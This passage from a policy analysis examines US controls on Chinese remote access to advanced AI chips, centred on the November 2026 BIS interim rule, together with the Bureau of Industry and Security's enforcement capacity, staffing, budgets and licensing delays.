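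The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new one is not among the three China bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The Senate has its own text, S. 3519, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A renter could look for a kind of service that the definition leaves out.

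### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued an interim final rule without the bill. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the sale of computing time largely outside export law but controls the supply of chips to data centres that sell computing time to Chinese companies.

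A seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it may approve some rentals.

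BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. It is low enough that INF Tech's 2,300 chips would reach about seven times the limit, though Tan judged them far too few to train a new frontier model.

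Even an operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company. One that was already doing so when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Operators, sellers and foreign chip factories must look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

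The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher-than-normal risk of physical diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exemption makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Malaysia than for a local competitor.

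### A rental in Malaysia

Suppose a Shanghai company wants to train a model on 2,000 H100s at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur owned by a Malaysian firm. In early 2026 the Malaysian firm could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to the Shanghai company, which could upload its data, train for three months and take the model back to China. Under BIS's guidance of May 2026, the Shanghai company would have needed a licence to buy the same chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, even to do the same training in the same building.

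Since 19 November, the Malaysian firm's supplier has needed a licence for new chips because of both the country and the customer. The 2,000 H100s come to about 32 million units, well over the threshold. If the firm already has the chips, it needs a licence before the rental begins. If the rental began before the rule, the February deadline applies.

The Shanghai company might try other arrangements. The table assumes that the company is the data centre's only Chinese customer and that the work is not for a recommender system.

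| Chips and data centre | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s, Malaysian owner, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, for new chips |
| 700 H100s, Malaysian owner, in Malaysia | No | Yes, for new chips |
| 2,000 H100s, American owner, in Malaysia | Yes | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
| 2,000 H100s, Japanese owner, in Japan | Yes | No |
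| 2,000 H100s, American owner, in Virginia | Apparently not | No |

The Virginia case is uncertain because the rule refers to data centres "wherever located". But the licence requirement still depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and a purchase inside the United States is none of these. The Shanghai company's simplest legal response may be to rent from an American data centre.

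### Doubts about authority and enforcement

BIS's legal position is strongest for new chips, because sending them abroad is plainly an export. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce who testified alongside Harrell in 2024, described the 2018 law as an "extraordinary grant of congressional authority" over items, uses and activities. The remote access bill that the House passed would let BIS regulate the access itself and reach data centres in the United States, neither of which the November rule clearly does. This weakens any argument by opponents that the House would not have passed the bill if BIS already had the power.

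BIS's legal basis is less certain for chips that are already abroad. It treats a switch to serving Chinese customers as a new transfer, although the chips have the same owner and have not moved. If the rental began before the rule, their use has not changed either. This may be why BIS threatens operators with such rentals with future export restrictions instead of a fine. The threat is still serious for any operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Operators may have relied on BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed those contracts.

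The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A think-tank fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS now has to interpret and enforce terms that other agencies drafted, although this does not make the rule invalid.

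It is hard in practice to know who is renting chips and what for. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company or a foreign reseller, hide its location with a virtual private network, or divide its work among data centres so that each stays below the threshold. BIS anticipated this last tactic by counting "linked" data centres together if they share resources and work as one system. Training a single large model across several sites requires such links, so the provision should make that training harder to disguise. It will do less about smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model or answering users' questions, which a company can run at separate sites.

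The exemption for recommender systems may be harder still to police. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs recommender systems and trains language models, and the same chips can do both. An operator would have to look at what its customer is running to tell which use it is. Tan notes that cloud providers can do this but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy.

Foreign governments could help, but Wolf told the 2024 hearing that allies generally lack the legal authority to control exports by end use. The rule instead threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). When Washington extended export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025,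 China restricted rare-earth exports, partly in response to American tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, so a similar threat could persuade Washington to suspend the remote-access rule as well.

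## Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security can do the job

The remedies described so far all depend on officials who can carry them out. The remote-access rule of November 2026 alone will require BIS to handle a new kind of licence application and monitor many more foreign data centres. In 2024, Harrell proposed more money for BIS and the other export-control offices, and a unit of economists inside BIS.

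### Harrell on money and economists

Harrell urged Congress to expand the budgets of BIS and the agencies that work with it, because the wider controls he wanted would mean looking for chokepoints in 18 fields of technology, which would take more staff than policing semiconductors. He did not specify an amount of money or a number of posts in his written testimony or in the hearing transcript published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Commissioner Michael Kuiken spoke most bluntly about the shortage, saying that BIS lacked the money, people and technology for its task. His impression was that much of the bureau's work was still done on paper.

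Harrell suggested that BIS could get more out of the same staff by concentrating on large violators. He told the commissioners that the Treasury's sanctions office brought many small cases before 2001, then switched to far fewer cases against large violators. A bank that might once have expected a fine of $300,000 to $1.2 million could now face one of $500 million. BIS seems to be moving the same way. Its head of export enforcement, Peters (2026), told a House subcommittee that the bureau was concentrating on cases likely to deter others, and that its $252 million settlement that month was the most the law allowed. Large fines deter companies with assets and a reputation to protect, but they don't deter smugglers who work through shell companies.

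Harrell wanted Congress to require a unit of economists at BIS, because the value of lost exports is a poor measure of a control's cost. His model was at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs financial sanctions. It created an Office of the Chief Economist in 2023 to study what sanctions achieve and what they cost.

Suppose a control stops an American company from selling $1 billion of chips a year to China, of which $600 million would have been profit. If the company can sell 70 percent of those chips elsewhere at the same price, it loses $180 million in profit. If a Chinese rival also grows by selling to its new customers and later takes $500 million of the company's sales in other countries, that costs another $300 million at the same profit margin. The total loss is then $480 million a year, less than half the value of the blocked sales to China, and most of it comes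 from sales lost in other countries. With a stronger rival, the total could exceed $1 billion.

The economists would therefore have to estimate how far sellers can find other buyers, how quickly foreign substitutes appear and what companies spend on compliance. They could not easily put a price on a delay to a Chinese weapons programme, so officials would still have to judge whether the benefit was worth the cost.

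### What a doubled budget bought

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025). Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2024, BIS's annual funding rose by $97 million, or 104 percent, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

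Funding rose 52 percent after inflation, and much of the increase paid for new duties. Of the 182 added positions, 104 went to an office that BIS set up to keep risky foreign technology, such as Chinese software in connected cars, out of American supply chains. The two branches that police exports, Export Administration and Export Enforcement, grew by 20 percent in eleven years, from 388 positions to 465.

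Nearly all of that growth was in enforcement. Export Administration, which judges licence applications and writes rules, went from 217 positions to 218. It processed 24,782 applications in 2013, about 114 per position, and 37,943 in 2023, about 174 per position. Additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465 a year. Some other work shrank, including requests to classify products, so the total load per person probably grew less than the number of applications per position. Enforcement staffing kept pace better, with positions increasing by 44 percent and checks on foreign buyers by 46 percent.

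These counts cannot show how many people BIS needs, because they leave out how long each task takes. The bureau last worked out its staffing needs in 2016, in a study meant to guide its budgets through fiscal 2022. GAO found no mention of the study in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS officials said volatile budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead. That is understandable, but it leaves Congress with little basis for deciding how much money it would take to fund the bureau "appropriately," as Harrell asked.

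### Requests, appropriations and people at work

The second Trump administration has asked for much more money for BIS. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal 2025, and the table shows later figures in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414 | Not yet |

The House committee's fiscal 2026 bill matched the administration's request for BIS (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025). The Senate committee offered far less (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). President Trump signed the final act on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The enacted figure of $235 million is calculated from the House Appropriations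 Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, which puts the 2027 House bill $215 million above the 2026 level.

The House Appropriations Committee approved that bill 32 to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate committee's draft text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November. Neither bill is law, and a stopgap holds spending at current levels until 11 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

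Almost all of the increase requested for 2026 was for enforcement. Peters said the request would have raised the enforcement branch's funding by 123 percent. The branch had $87 million in fiscal 2025, so it would have received about $107 million of the $112 million increase. Congress provided $44 million more for the whole bureau.

The Commerce Department wants 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists for fiscal 2027, at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Mollenkamp's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The entire enforcement branch had 247 funded positions in 2024. BIS also plans to increase its officers stationed abroad from 12 to 30. If those officers did all of the roughly 1,500 checks BIS makes each year, the load would fall from about 126 checks each to 50. The real loads are lower because agents sent from the United States do some of the checks.

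At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 585 funded positions were vacant, which left about 533 employees. By the spring of 2026, the staff had shrunk by 101 people, or 19 percent, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg report. That leaves about 430. The bureau aimed to add 100 people by July, which would roughly restore its 2024 staffing if nobody else left.

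The bureau has lost much of its staff's experience. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had gone, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of its twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. The office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff. Harrell had wanted more work with allies, and had backed Kevin Wolf's proposal for a senior envoy to persuade other governments. Bloomberg's figures rest partly on LinkedIn profiles and anonymous interviews. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

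### Money, management or politics

BIS officials mainly blame a lack of money. Peters told Congress that smuggling was growing faster than the bureau's resources and that violators took advantage of its small staff. This explanation is plausible, given that the alleged Super Micro conspiracy involved goods worth almost thirty times the enforcement branch's 2025 budget.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. In fiscal 2025, enforcement brought in $192 million in penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, more than three times its funding. That total is a poor predictor of what another agent would bring in, because a few cases dominate it. A $95 million settlement with the design-software company Cadence may account for half of the year's penalties.

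The bureau also has trouble sharing information, a problem that has less to do with money. The departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside BIS, but GAO found that their officials could not easily see everything BIS knew. BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that few people at the other agencies can open. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing a licence just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS would have to share more.

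Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without telling them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Even if they were, Defense officials learned of the removals only when they searched old files for precedents, which is a poor way for partner agencies to work. Better data systems would be cheap compared with agents. BIS asked for $3.5 million in fiscal 2025 to begin modernising its computers, about what seven of the enforcement posts it now wants would cost.

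The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one for a long-term workforce plan. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would also reform licensing and create technical advisory committees. These reforms would improve licensing decisions but do little to stop smugglers who never apply for licences.

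Old computers are a less plausible cause of the slowdown in licensing since 2025. TTNews reports that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025 than the year before. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 38 days for all applications in fiscal 2023. The two averages cover different kinds of application, so the wait for a given licence may not have doubled.

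A person familiar with the bureau attributed part of the fall in processed licences to a 15 percent drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these could account for most of the fall, but they cannot explain the long waits in early 2025. The shutdown came in the autumn, and fewer applications should have shortened queues. Staff had instructions to suspend licensing in early 2025. Several people also told Bloomberg that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on a veto over nearly every licence and that Lutnick often wanted the final word. The person familiar with the bureau denied the account of Lutnick's role and said that closer control had not caused a backlog.

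Slow licensing takes up the time of the people who write the rules and understand the products, though it is different from weak enforcement and may even keep some chips out of the wrong hands. Political decisions also limit what enforcement can achieve. The 2025 trade truce suspended the rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, so the Bureau could no longer enforce it, however many agents it had.

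The administration has also chosen to shift its emphasis from guidance to penalties. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) also describes the Commerce Department engaging less with industry. Harrell wanted both big cases and more exchange of information with companies, and the exchange of information is now falling behind.

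BIS has been short of money for years, which probably best explains why it made so few checks abroad. Political decisions and the loss of experienced staff better explain the disruption since early 2025. Funding does not explain it, because the bureau's budget was flat and then rose over that period.

### The government's share of chip sales

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. Harrell objected that month that such a share gives the licensing agency a reason to approve the sales. On $10 billion of sales, the government would collect $1.5 billion, more than six times what Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2026. A licensing officer would gain nothing personally from an approval. Pressure to approve sales would come from senior officials, and it matters more if those officials are deciding individual licences.

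Officials are supposed to decide whether a sale endangers national security, and a payment does not make a dangerous sale safer. The deal's defenders can reply that if the government is going to allow a sale anyway, taxpayers may as well benefit. Even so, the deal is legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for licence applications.

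It is hard to tell whether the money has changed any decision, because the administration also had diplomatic and commercial reasons to allow the sales. Mollenkamp reports that China had still bought no H200s by the following spring, so the larger share agreed for that chip had brought in nothing. Harrell objects to the incentive, which exists whether or not anyone has acted on it. Relying on fines to justify the enforcement budget creates a similar problem, since agents would have reason to pursue a rich company that made mistakes rather than a penniless one that smuggled chips.

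### Do wider controls need more staff?

Harrell wanted the United States to keep expanding its controls and to slow China's military industry well before any crisis. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg compared this approach to Western policy towards the Soviet Union.

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War controls through a committee called CoCom. The committee had no enforcement powers, and each member policed its own exporters. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, using export papers that described a simpler model. The authorities learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company wrote to CoCom. A longer list of controlled goods gave customs officers more to recognise and allies more to argue about. CoCom's members cut the list substantially at the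 start of the 1990s, as the Cold War ended.

One case cannot prove that the fraud would have been caught with a shorter list. Giovanna Cinelli, a lawyer on Harrell's panel, gave a more direct example of the strain on staff. She recalled that the Pentagon used to publish binders of critical technologies, with charts showing which countries had mastered them. She said that in the 1990s the official in charge told Congress he would have liked to continue the work but had no budget for it.

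Harrell partly recognized the danger. He endorsed the Biden administration's principle of a "high fence around a small yard", meaning strict controls on few technologies, and he asked for more staff. But 18 fields plus aerospace cover many technologies. When BIS revises a chip rule to cover a new Nvidia product, it can use officers who already know the technology and the buyers. A new control on quantum computers needs different experts, whom BIS would have to recruit while losing the ones it has. Harrell's economists could help by identifying old controls that are no longer worth the effort. Wolf told the commissioners that a control can lose its effect in 20 years or in two days, depending on how fast foreign suppliers fill the gap.

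Country-wide rules can save staff time if they are close to outright bans. Harrell made this argument about the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. He said individual reviews take "enormous resources" even when officials know they will refuse, so banning a few kinds of Chinese investment would let them concentrate on the doubtful cases. He was not discussing export licences, but the same reasoning applies to them. An entity-based control requires evidence against each firm, while under a presumption of denial BIS does not have to investigate every Chinese buyer, and few sellers will bother to apply.

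Case-by-case review, which now applies to the H200, removes much of this saving. Even with country-wide controls, BIS must still identify Chinese buyers in third countries. A flat ban on the H200 would therefore relieve the depleted licensing staff, but BIS would still need the extra officers abroad.
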